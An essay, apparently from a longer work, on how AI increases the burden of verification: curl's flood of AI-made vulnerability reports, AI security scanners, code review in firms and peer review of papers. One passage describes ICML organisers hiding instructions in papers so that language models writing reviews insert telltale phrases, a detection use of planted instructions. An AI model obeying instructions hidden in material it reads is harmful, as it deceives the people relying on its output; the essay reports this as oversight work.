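curl is a free program and code library for moving data across the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. His *The pressure* (2026) estimates that phones, cars, televisions and online services contain some 30 billion copies of curl. The people who maintain it take its errors personally. In 2025 Stenberg belonged to a seven-person security team that read every report of a claimed vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit. AI flooded this team with reports twice. The first flood was mostly false reports, and the second, which was mostly accurate, made more work for the team.

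### What a bounty pays for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine vulnerability to the people who can fix it. curl ran one from April 2019 to January 2026, with rewards of roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. The top reward, for a critical flaw, was $10,000, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). For most of that time the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into.

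Curl's bug bounty worked well for years. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Of the first 477 reports, about 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. The team could tolerate the reports that described neither because the worst of them took only a few minutes to dismiss. Even then, Stenberg warned that "the better crap we get, the worse the problem gets."

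For each flaw, the fund paid most of the money to the finder and a fifth to curl, or roughly $250 to $300 on the average award of $1,220. The curl team earned nothing for a false report, however long it took to disprove.

### Reports about code that did not exist

In May 2025 someone sent the curl project a report of a "novel exploit" against its support for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but the output was made up and the function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl. Stenberg said in a 2026 conference talk, reported by Brockmeier, that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

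The share of reports that the team confirmed fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Obvious AI fabrications were only part of the cause. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025* counts 32 reports so far that year, of which two were genuine, ten were ordinary bugs and six were plainly AI inventions. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent many of the other bad reports, in ways that were harder to spot.

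Three or four people each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If a reporter spent ten minutes producing a report with a chatbot, the team spent 9 to 72 times as long checking it. Only one report in 20 was genuine, so the team spent at least 30 hours for every real vulnerability, and its share of the bounty came to at most $10 an hour. But a reporter with a 1% chance of being right could expect about $12 for ten minutes' work.

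The team tried several deterrents before ending the bounty on 31 January 2026. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. It also ridiculed them publicly, which helped a little.

It is hard to tell how much the bounty contributed to the flood of reports. Stenberg thought it was a big part of the explanation, but HackerOne, which handled curl's reports, told him that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase. In early February he wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. The fabricated reports had practically disappeared by spring, but AI models were improving over the same months, and the project had also moved its reports to another site in February. Stenberg (2026)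 called that move a mistake in *curl security moves again* and moved the reports back on 1 March.

### The entry fee that curl did not charge

People repeatedly suggested that curl charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report proved genuine. While a bounty exists, the fee would deter guessers but have little effect on experts. With a $50 fee, a reporter with a 1% chance of being right would on average lose almost $50 in fees and win $12 in bounties, while a skilled researcher with a 50% chance would lose $25 and win $610.

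Stenberg's objections to a fee were mostly practical. Taking payments from all over the world and handling refunds and disputes would add work for an overworked team. Some people who had found real flaws would be unable or unwilling to pay. He had also called the idea rather hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Dropping the bounty took away the guesser's $12 without anyone having to handle money, though he said the project might need a fee later.

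A fee refunded only for vulnerabilities would have worked badly during the second flood of reports. Many of those reporters had found a real bug but misjudged whether it was a vulnerability, so they would have paid to submit useful information.

### Why a correct report takes longer

Reports picked up again in March 2026. By late May more than one was arriving each day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, the confirmed share had returned to about 15%. Another 43% or so were ordinary bugs. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months and that all involved AI to some extent.

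The team can close a false report once somebody notices that the function it describes does not exist. When the behaviour is real, the team must work out whether the documentation already allows it, whether an attacker could use it and how much harm would follow. If it is a vulnerability, they also write a patch, trace which release introduced the flaw and publish an advisory, and they discuss all of this with the reporter. According to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the work takes hours to days per issue, and better reports take more time, though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

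AI tools now often supply a reproducer, a script that triggers the problem. Running it shows whether curl misbehaves, but not whether the misbehaviour matters. Many reports rely on combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The reports also take work to read, since a typical one is hundreds of lines long and often repetitive.

If Stenberg spent a full 50-hour week on reports and six colleagues spent three hours each, the figure he once mentioned for volunteers with little time, the team would have roughly 68 hours a week. By the team's own estimates, two reports a week in mid-2025 took between 3 and 24 hours in total. Seven a week would take between 10 and 84. For several days in October 2026 about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, and a full week at that rate would take at least 105 hours.

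### A month without reports

No law obliges the team to fix anything, because open-source software normally comes without guarantees. Stenberg gives other reasons for reading the reports. Ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed, no matter who or what found it. It would also damage curl's reputation, and a few members of the team sell support contracts that promise secure releases. In *The pressure* he also cites conscience and pride, and mentions that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

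The team also cannot throw out all the minor reports. Confirmed vulnerabilities get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and reporters can appeal a refusal. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if curl refuses an entry for a real vulnerability, somebody else will issue it.

The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 and did not answer one that arrived by email anyway. Stenberg's blog posts, including *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), describe almost immediate relief, a question or two from paying customers and no emergency. He had promised to keep serving paying customers during the pause, so he half expected worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did. He said he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause. The pause did not slow the tools, and the reports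 returned.

### Forty-five claims from Anthropic

In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 of them, one of medium severity and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
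|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last claim had the matter backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities. Of these reports, 41 (91%) identified a genuine problem, but the curl team accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities, partly because it had recently become stricter about accepting flaws as low-severity vulnerabilities. It is also not always clear whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. An early count by the security firm VulnCheck listed six confirmed among the first 34 claims, so the team apparently changed its mind about at least one.

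Even at the 2025 minimum of 1.5 hours a report, 45 claims would take about 68 hours, the whole week in the calculation above. Stenberg passed them to his colleagues over several days to make the load easier to handle. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to study the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved on 18 November, and the team had not yet looked at another 23 findings that Anthropic had labelled ordinary bugs. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

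Leaving would have a downside, though. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a machine that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg praised the report, which came with a complete setup for reproducing the attack, and the team confirmed it within hours. A good report can be quick to check when the danger is clear, but checking tends to take longer when the behaviour is real and the harm is doubtful.

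### Limits on what comes in

Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, on the site where it develops the code, and to keep only high and critical ones private. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) invites anyone to comment on a claim or object to a verdict. Attackers can read the same pages, which gives them more time to exploit a flaw before a fix reaches users. He accepts this risk for lesser flaws because he sees no way to avoid it.

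The higher bar for a "low" severity rating also saves other work. An ordinary bug still needs a fix, but it does not need a CVE entry or an advisory, and thousands of companies do not have to react to it. An overworked team might set the bar to suit its workload, but outsiders have some chance of noticing because the verdicts are public.

The team can use automated tests to screen pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, but has no equivalent for reports. About 200 automated jobs build and test each pull request, and no person needs to look at it until it passes. This kept pull requests manageable through the first flood. By October 2026, AI-assisted pull requests were rising steeply, and some contributors did not seem to understand the changes they had submitted. The team now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. A firm could discuss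 such problems with its employees, but curl's contributors are often strangers.

HackerOne has added its own limits. Its *Navigating the AI Wave* says people must now verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme, which makes it harder for a banned reporter to return under a new name. Software also closes reports that are clear spam or duplicates.

curl is a fairly good test of the two explanations for failed review, because its checks cost far more than the reports do and its reviewers care a great deal about missing something. If the cost ratio alone decided the outcome, the team should have started closing reports unread, which is the equivalent here of signing a brief unread. Instead it let reports wait, restricted intake and asked for help, as the stake explanation predicts. The evidence is one project, described mostly by the man who leads it, and nobody seems to have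 audited the rejected reports for real flaws. Caring also has a limit as a safeguard if the people who care wear out.

### More findings than fixes

The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded curl's bounty, ran into the same problem. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for discoveries and 20% for fixes, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. In spring 2026 it stopped taking new submissions. HackerOne said AI had made discovery faster and changed the balance between findings and the capacity to deal with them. Rewards for finding flaws make sense while flaws are hard to find, but they add to the backlog once maintainers have more reports than they can handle.

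Anthropic's public ledger gives an idea of the imbalance. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. By 2 November Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck sorted the listed ones:

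| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

According to the ledger, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. In roughly two months, the ledger had gained 4,613 findings but only 15 fixes.

The count of 217 fixes is probably too low. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes while the ledger showed 202. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly patch flaws they find in their own products, and those patches don't appear in the ledger. Many of the reports were also recent. Even if the true number of fixes were twice as high, more than nine in ten of the reported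 flaws would still be open.

Anthropic faced the checking problem before the maintainers did. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. OSS Scanner avoids this backlog by sending findings straight to projects that ask for them, so their maintainers now do checking that Anthropic used to handle. Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity compared the flaws that both had rated and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

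Having AI write the fixes as well may not close the gap. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six vulnerabilities, and most attempts left a route of attack open or changed how the program behaved. They chose complicated flaws, so the models might do better on the minor ones that fill curl's queue.

### The $315 scan

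In his October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding and $72 an hour for a security engineer, reviewing them would cost $128,160, about 400 times as much as the scan.

The 1,780 hours are an estimate of work that nobody did. The multiplication is right, but it assumes that an engineer examines every finding, and Contrast Security concedes that many are not worth examining. Checking only the 1,000 findings the scanner rated high would cost $36,000. An engineer could also check 100 at random for $3,600 and abandon the list if nearly all were noise. Either shortcut could miss something, especially since the company found the scanner's severity ratings inconsistent. Contrast Security also sells a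 competing approach that monitors programs while they run, so it has a reason to make scanning look expensive.

Software can do some of the sorting. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 bounty reports in the first half of 2026 and built an AI system that assesses each one for about $2. Its assessments matched those of Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. Assessing the 3,560 findings at that price would cost about $7,100, but at the same rate of agreement the system would differ from an engineer on about 530 of them. Contrast Security got worse results from a panel of three AI models, which confirmed 15% of 523 findings and left 57% undecided. Engineers then judged half of the confirmed findings to be false alarms.

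Contrast Security tried a more careful scan, in which specialised AI agents traced how data moved through the program, and the findings were better. From a partial run, the company estimated that scanning the whole application would cost between $43,000 and $107,000, or between $65,000 and $150,000 with the engineers' time included. If the two low estimates describe the same case, and the two high estimates do too, checking would cost roughly half as much as scanning, down from 400 times as much. The total cost could be anywhere from half the original total to slightly more than it.

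## Code review inside software firms

The curl team reviews reports from strangers and can turn them away. Inside a software firm, the author of a change and its reviewer usually have the same employer, who can tell people to write less and review more. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that directors began describing review as the new bottleneck around January 2026, when AI models started writing more and better code at most companies.

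### From pull request to release

A developer usually starts from a ticket that describes a bug or a new feature. She writes the code on a separate copy of the project, called a branch, and saves her progress in small steps called commits. When the code is ready, she opens a pull request, and automated tests normally run on it. A colleague then reads the change, asks for revisions and eventually approves it. Either the developer or the colleague merges it into the main version of the code. Later the team packages many merged changes into a release, the version customers receive.

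According to MetaCTO's *Code Review Is the New Bottleneck (And What to Do About It)*, a reviewer has to understand the change, compare it with what the author intended, look at unusual cases, judge whether the tests cover enough, consider security and decide whether the code belongs in the system. Tests can do only part of this work. If the change adds discount codes to a shop, a test can confirm that a 10% code takes 10% off an ordinary order, but the reviewer still has to ask what happens when a customer uses two codes at once or returns half the order.

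### Longer queues at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The 14 November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

The firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. Suppose pull requests at one firm wait ten hours for a reviewer before it adopts agents and eighteen hours afterwards, while the wait at firms without agents rises from ten hours to twelve. They would attribute six of the eight extra hours to the agents. This works only if waits in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Chen and Stratton think they would have, because legal approval, security checks and pilots delay adoption by different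 amounts for reasons mostly unrelated to a firm's growth. A firm that adopted early because it was already pushing for more output would be an exception.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports these results from the November version:

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
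| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Tickets resolved | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%. It would have more than doubled if there were 35.7% more reviews and each took 58.5% more work, so "active review time" probably includes hours when the reviewer is waiting for the author to reply. Because review labour grew about as much as the number of lines of code, reviewers seem to have spent roughly the same effort on each line as before, while leaving more comments on each change.

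The firms coped partly by moving people's time from coding to review. If total hours for the two activities stayed the same, the estimates imply that review's share grew from about a third to about half.

The figure for finished work is less certain. The August version, which covered 718 firms through March 2026, ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved tickets, but the November estimate is above that limit. Better agents in the five extra months may explain the difference, but the set of firms also changed. In both versions, reviews took longer and drew more comments.

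### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included undetected AI users.

They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task away and return a pull request. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, according to the version of May 2026:

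| Output | Autocomplete, 2022 | Interactive agents, 2025 | Autonomous agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported |

Demirer and colleagues add up the three generations and find about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The fall from 180% to 30% somewhat exaggerates the loss, because autonomous agents count towards commits but cannot publish releases. Without the agents, the increases are about 145% for commits and 30% for releases.

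The release figures also cover a smaller group, only developers who had published a release in the eleven weeks before adoption, and they vary by tool. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, by about 1% among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent, and hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages to explain why the gains shrink. At each stage, people combine the previous stage's output with their own work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, extra code is useless without extra human work, and if it is very high, extra code could replace nearly all of that work.

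The paper's estimate is 0.25, close to the value in the shoe example. In the model, doubling the code without adding human effort at the next stage raises that stage's output by about 43%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 59%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more.

Demirer and colleagues fitted the 0.25 to autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. When they used it to predict the effects of interactive agents, the actual increases in files, commits and pull requests were much larger than predicted, probably because agents also help at those later stages. The limit can therefore change as tools improve.

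Besides reviewing code, people design features, test them and decide when a release is ready, and many public projects have a single developer and no reviewer. Demirer and colleagues did not time reviews, so Chen and Stratton have better evidence that review in particular is slowing work down. More releases may not lead to more use, either. The number of new iPhone apps released each month at least doubled between early 2025 and April 2026, to about 100,000, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months.

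### Two forecasts for 2031

Chen and Stratton used their own model to simulate the next five years. If AI keeps speeding up coding but review continues at its present pace, software output would rise 57.8% above today's level by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output would rise by 341.4%.

Output levels off in the first forecast because extra code eventually mostly just lengthens the review queue. Both figures depend on how fast coding improves over five years, which nobody knows, so the gap between them is more informative than either one.

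A gap that large gives managers a strong reason to press for faster reviews. Woodruff points out that they could speed up reviews with smaller changes, better tests and tools that make code easier to understand. They could also set a target for approval times, or let one AI model approve another's work. All of these methods would reduce the average approval time, so a manager who watched only that number could not tell whether anyone still understood the code.

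### Changes merged without review

Faros, which also sells software for tracking engineering teams, has published figures that look worse. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises Faros's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their average pull request was 154% larger, their reviews took 91% longer and they had 9% more bugs.

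Most of this describes a backlog. Faros has also reported a rise in changes merged without any human review, which would be a more direct sign of review collapse. But review coverage depends on the share of changes that go unreviewed. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month, ten of them unreviewed, and AI raises the total to 198. If 13 are now unreviewed, the number has risen by 30% but coverage has improved from 90% to 93%. If 40 are unreviewed, coverage has fallen to 80%. The type of unreviewed change also matters, since many teams let software merge routine updates automatically.

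The three sets of data differ in what they can show:

| | Chen and Stratton | Demirer and colleagues | Faros, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 655 firms that use Jellyfish | Over 100,000 developers with public projects | 1,255 teams |
| Comparison | Early adopters with later ones | Adopters with similar developers a year earlier | Teams with high AI use with others |
| Evidence on review | Waiting time, comments, labour | None | Review time |
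| Data supplier sells | Tools for tracking engineers | AI coding tools (Microsoft) | Tools for tracking engineers |

The Faros comparison is the weakest evidence of cause and effect because teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways. For example, they may work on newer products, where people write more code and find more bugs anyway.

Faros and Jellyfish both gain if managers believe that AI has created a bottleneck and that they need software to find it. Jellyfish used a preliminary version of the Harvard paper to advise customers to map their pipelines and look for where work gets stuck. Chen and Stratton say that Jellyfish checked their manuscript only for confidential information and that the conclusions are their own. Both companies share this commercial interest, so it cannot easily explain why one set of figures looks worse than the other.

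The results may be compatible. A firm can have both a longer review queue and lower review coverage, because a developer who has waited three days for a reviewer has more reason to merge without one. Average approval time excludes pull requests that nobody approved, so an increase can't show how many changes skipped review. The average can also rise while many reviews are nominal, if reviewers approve half the changes at a glance and study the other half for much longer than before.

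It is also getting harder to decide what counts as a review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that an AI agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site, so a recorded approval no longer shows that a person read the code. In the Harvard sample, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

### Why review seems to have held

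Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the Harvard paper. Rubber-stamping certainly happens, and it is older than AI. In *party of one for code review*, Beck remembers feeling relieved when colleagues readily approved his changes, but uneasy about whether anyone had looked at them. But these 655 firms had more comments, more review labour and no clear rise in bug reports, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of code review.

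One likely reason is that in 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with the part of the program that the change affected. Such a reviewer needs less time to see what a change does and is more likely to notice what it might break. The need for familiarity also helps explain the queue, because few people know any given part of a large program, and a new employee may need months to learn it.

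Reviewers who know the code well probably also have more at stake. Someone who works on a piece of code every week will have to build on whatever she approves, and may be the one called when it fails. A reviewer from another team might never hear of the change again. Chen and Stratton's data don't separate this motive from knowledge of the code, since the two usually go together. Firms that rotate responsibility for failures could help separate them. If reviewers who know the code well became less careful in the weeks when someone else dealt with failures, that would suggest that having a stake makes them more careful.

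Automated tests may also have helped keep bug reports steady. They run no matter how busy reviewers are, so they could have done this even if reviewers had become less careful. But tests don't write review comments, so they can't explain why reviewers commented more on each change.

Many firms also set GitHub to block a merge until a colleague has approved it, so unreviewed work waits by default and piles up when reviewers are busy. Catalini, Hui and Wu's core model leaves out the possibility that unreviewed work waits. The block doesn't guarantee a real review, since an impatient colleague can still click "approve".

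A firm may also limit what its developers submit. The programmer Ronacher describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from people its maintainers trust. A manager can hardly shut out her own staff this way, but she can cap the size of each pull request or the number each developer may have open.

Finally, the firms in the Harvard sample may be unusual. They pay for software that tracks their engineers, and *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier analysis by Chen and Stratton, used data from 500 client firms that had agreed to take part in research. Comparing early adopters with later ones removes lasting differences between these firms, but doesn't show what happens at firms that never signed up. Careless firms may be less likely to buy such software, though Faros's customers buy similar software.

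Management pressure may matter more than which software a firm buys. Some companies now set output targets, such as the "2x mandate" at the firm studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). A company that doubles its pull requests needs about twice the reviewing hours to review each one as carefully as before. In the Harvard sample, pull requests rose by about a third, which is much easier for reviewers to handle.

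### What bug reports leave out

The steady number of bug reports is the best sign that reviewers in the Harvard sample were still catching errors, but calculating their detection rate would require knowing how many errors were in the code before review.

Suppose a team used to submit 100 changes a month, ten of them faulty, and its reviewers caught eight of those, so two reached customers. With AI, the team submits 136 changes a month, 20 of them faulty. If customers still report two faults a month, the reviewers may be catching 18 of the 20, an improvement from 80% to 90%. But they may be catching only 12, with eight faults reaching customers and six of those not yet noticed.

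Faults in code can stay hidden for a long time. A security flaw may go unreported until somebody attacks it, as curl's outside reports have shown. Chen and Stratton's data end in August 2026, when many firms had been using agents for only about a year, so the faults that take longest to appear would mostly be missing.

The number of bug reports also depends on people's habits. A busy engineer may fix a bug without opening a ticket for it, especially if an AI agent can repair it in two minutes. The number of reports would then stay flat even if there were more bugs. An AI tool that opens tickets by itself would raise the number.

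The count also doesn't show how much harm each bug did. A misplaced button and a failure that takes the whole service down for a day may each produce one ticket. The paper has no data on such failures, but in one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer said that AI-written commits had caused outages at the company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

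## Research papers and peer review

A researcher who referees a paper for a journal or conference may never see it again, whereas a programmer who approves a colleague's change may have to repair it later. The referee is usually unpaid, the authors never learn her name, and she rarely has to answer for an error she missed. *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition*, from the organisers of the large AI conference IJCAI, says it is easy to see why many researchers pay too little attention to reviewing, and that the growth in papers has made it "impossible" to ensure good reviews for all of them.

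### Five levels of checking

In October, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, studied the number of papers on arXiv, a free website where scientists post their work before peer review. As an experiment, he had an AI agent gather the data, analyse it and write the first draft. This took about 3.75 hours and 60 interactions with him. He estimates the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Some systems need no human help. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes an early one that wrote machine-learning papers for under $15 each, although coding errors ruined many of its experiments.

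A referee could check Contaldi's paper at five levels:

| Question | What the check would take | Does ordinary peer review cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the 20 references exist? | 20 minutes of lookups | Rarely in full |
| Do they support the text? | 10 hours of reading | A few of them at best |
| Does the analysis run? | His code, and about 80 minutes to download the data | Seldom |
| Are the data genuine? | A comparison with arXiv's public counts | Seldom |
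| Does the result replicate? | A new study, perhaps of another website's papers | No |

The first time assumes one minute per reference and the second assumes thirty, as in the legal brief example. The 80 minutes is how long the agent's own download took.

IJCAI asked its 2025 reviewers to judge whether results were reproducible "in principle" and did not require authors to share code or data. Without the code, a reviewer can judge only whether the description is detailed enough for someone to rebuild the method. Reviewers mostly consider whether the methods suit the question and whether the result is new and important, and they take much of the rest on trust.

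Even this limited review now takes longer than writing some papers. If three referees spend four hours each, their review takes 0.3 times as long as the writing for a paper written in a 40-hour week, and 3.2 times as long for one written in 3.75 hours.

AI can also make some checks faster. Contaldi's data are public, so a second agent could probably repeat his whole study in an afternoon. Replicating a mouse study, however, would require raising more mice. An agent could rerun the study's statistics, but they would come out the same whether the researchers had measured the mice or made up the numbers.

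### Forty thousand papers in a month

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and a record 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement, adds that the record month produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers.

Contaldi finds that two different things happened. From 2022 to 2025 the extra growth came from a boom in computer science, especially AI research, while papers in other fields grew by about 8% a year, close to arXiv's historical rate. In early 2026 other fields took off, a few months after companies released agents that could work for long periods with little supervision. The table shows how much submissions from January to September grew compared with the same months a year earlier:

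| Field | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24% | 33% |
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4% | 22% |
| Experimental particle physics | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

Theorists and experimenters in particle physics share conferences, funding and publishing habits, so a change in any of these should have affected both. Growth in papers sped up only among the theorists, which suggests that agents help most with research that people can do at a desk. The two groups look alike when measured by how far they are above their long-run trends, but the experimental trend is noisy. In mathematics, single-author papers rose by 70%, as you would expect if agents were replacing some collaborators.

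Contaldi counted papers but did not try to identify the ones AI had helped to write. Some other change in formal fields in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern, though he knows of none. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), authors disclosed substantive AI use in about 1% of mathematics preprints in March 2026 and 14% in early August. Mathematics submissions that August were 79% higher than a year before. If the two samples are comparable, papers with disclosed AI use account for at most a third of that growth. Many authors probably use AI without disclosing it, but nobody knows how many.

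In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2026) followed individual authors. They used software to detect AI-assisted abstracts and treated an author's first flagged abstract as the point when that author started using AI. After that, these authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science site SSRN.

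Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed that this method can show an increase where none exists. Suppose a detector flags one abstract in ten at random. An author can't be flagged in a month without papers, but has a 10% chance of being flagged in a month with one paper and a 27% chance in a month with three. The first flag therefore tends to fall in a busy month after quieter ones, so output seems to rise at "adoption". The researchers found the same pattern when they assigned flags at random, and in data from before ChatGPT.

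A reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), assigns random flags at the detector's actual rate and finds the artefact too small to explain the increase. It also identifies adoption in one year and measures output in another, which avoids the timing problem. But ambitious researchers may both write more and adopt AI sooner. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet established how much of the association is causal.

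Conferences have grown as well. *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a series of daily reports by the German Informatics Society (GI), lists 6,342 submissions and 858 acceptances. MyHuiban's *Conference Information* lists 5,651 submissions for 2024 and 5,404 for 2025, but it may count different tracks, and the 2026 meeting was held jointly with a European conference. Toby Walsh, who chaired the IJCAI programme in 2011, could read every abstract that year, which nobody could do in 2026.

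### Invented references in published papers

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers the papers that three language-technology conferences and their workshops published in 2024 (7,236 papers) and 2025 (10,606). Software checked each reference's title against a database, and the researchers searched by hand for any titles it could not match. About 300 papers, or 1.7%, contained at least one invented reference.

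*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and, after hand checking, confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. The researchers were deliberately cautious and may have cleared some fakes, but counting every suspicious reference would probably have exaggerated the problem many times over. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, confirmed inventions rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

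One of the 30 had a real title and the right venue, but none of its listed authors had written the paper. A search by title would have found a match, so the count of 300 papers may be too low.

Neither the authors nor the referees checked these papers' references thoroughly. As with the lawyers, the effort of checking is a poor explanation. The referees had little to lose, which explains it better. Many referees may also think that checking references is the authors' job. We don't know how many fake references referees caught, since rejected papers usually stay private.

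Better tools may soon make fabricated references rare. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI search tools made for researchers and found almost no fabrications, because the tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The tools still cited real papers for claims those papers did not support.

### Reviews written by AI

Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had written 21% of the reviews at ICLR, a major AI conference, in late 2025. The estimate came from Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software and so gains if people think the problem is large. The figure also depends on how often the software wrongly flags a human review. Assuming it catches every AI review, the true share is about 20% if it wrongly flags 1% of human reviews and about 12% if it wrongly flags 10%. It may also wrongly flag some people's reviews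 more often than others'. Contaldi cites a 2023 study that found detectors were biased against non-native English writers.

*ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes a different method, in which the organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers for language models to include particular phrases in their reviews. Human reviewers should rarely write those phrases by chance, but a reviewer who edits the model's text can remove them. ICML allowed some reviewers to use AI to understand papers and polish their own prose, but did not allow any reviewer to ask it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

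A referee who pastes in an AI review without reading the paper has reviewed it in name only, even though the AI review may be better than a hurried human one. The organisers could have asked a model themselves, and then they would at least have known which one they were using and could have tested it.

### Papers that are easier to check

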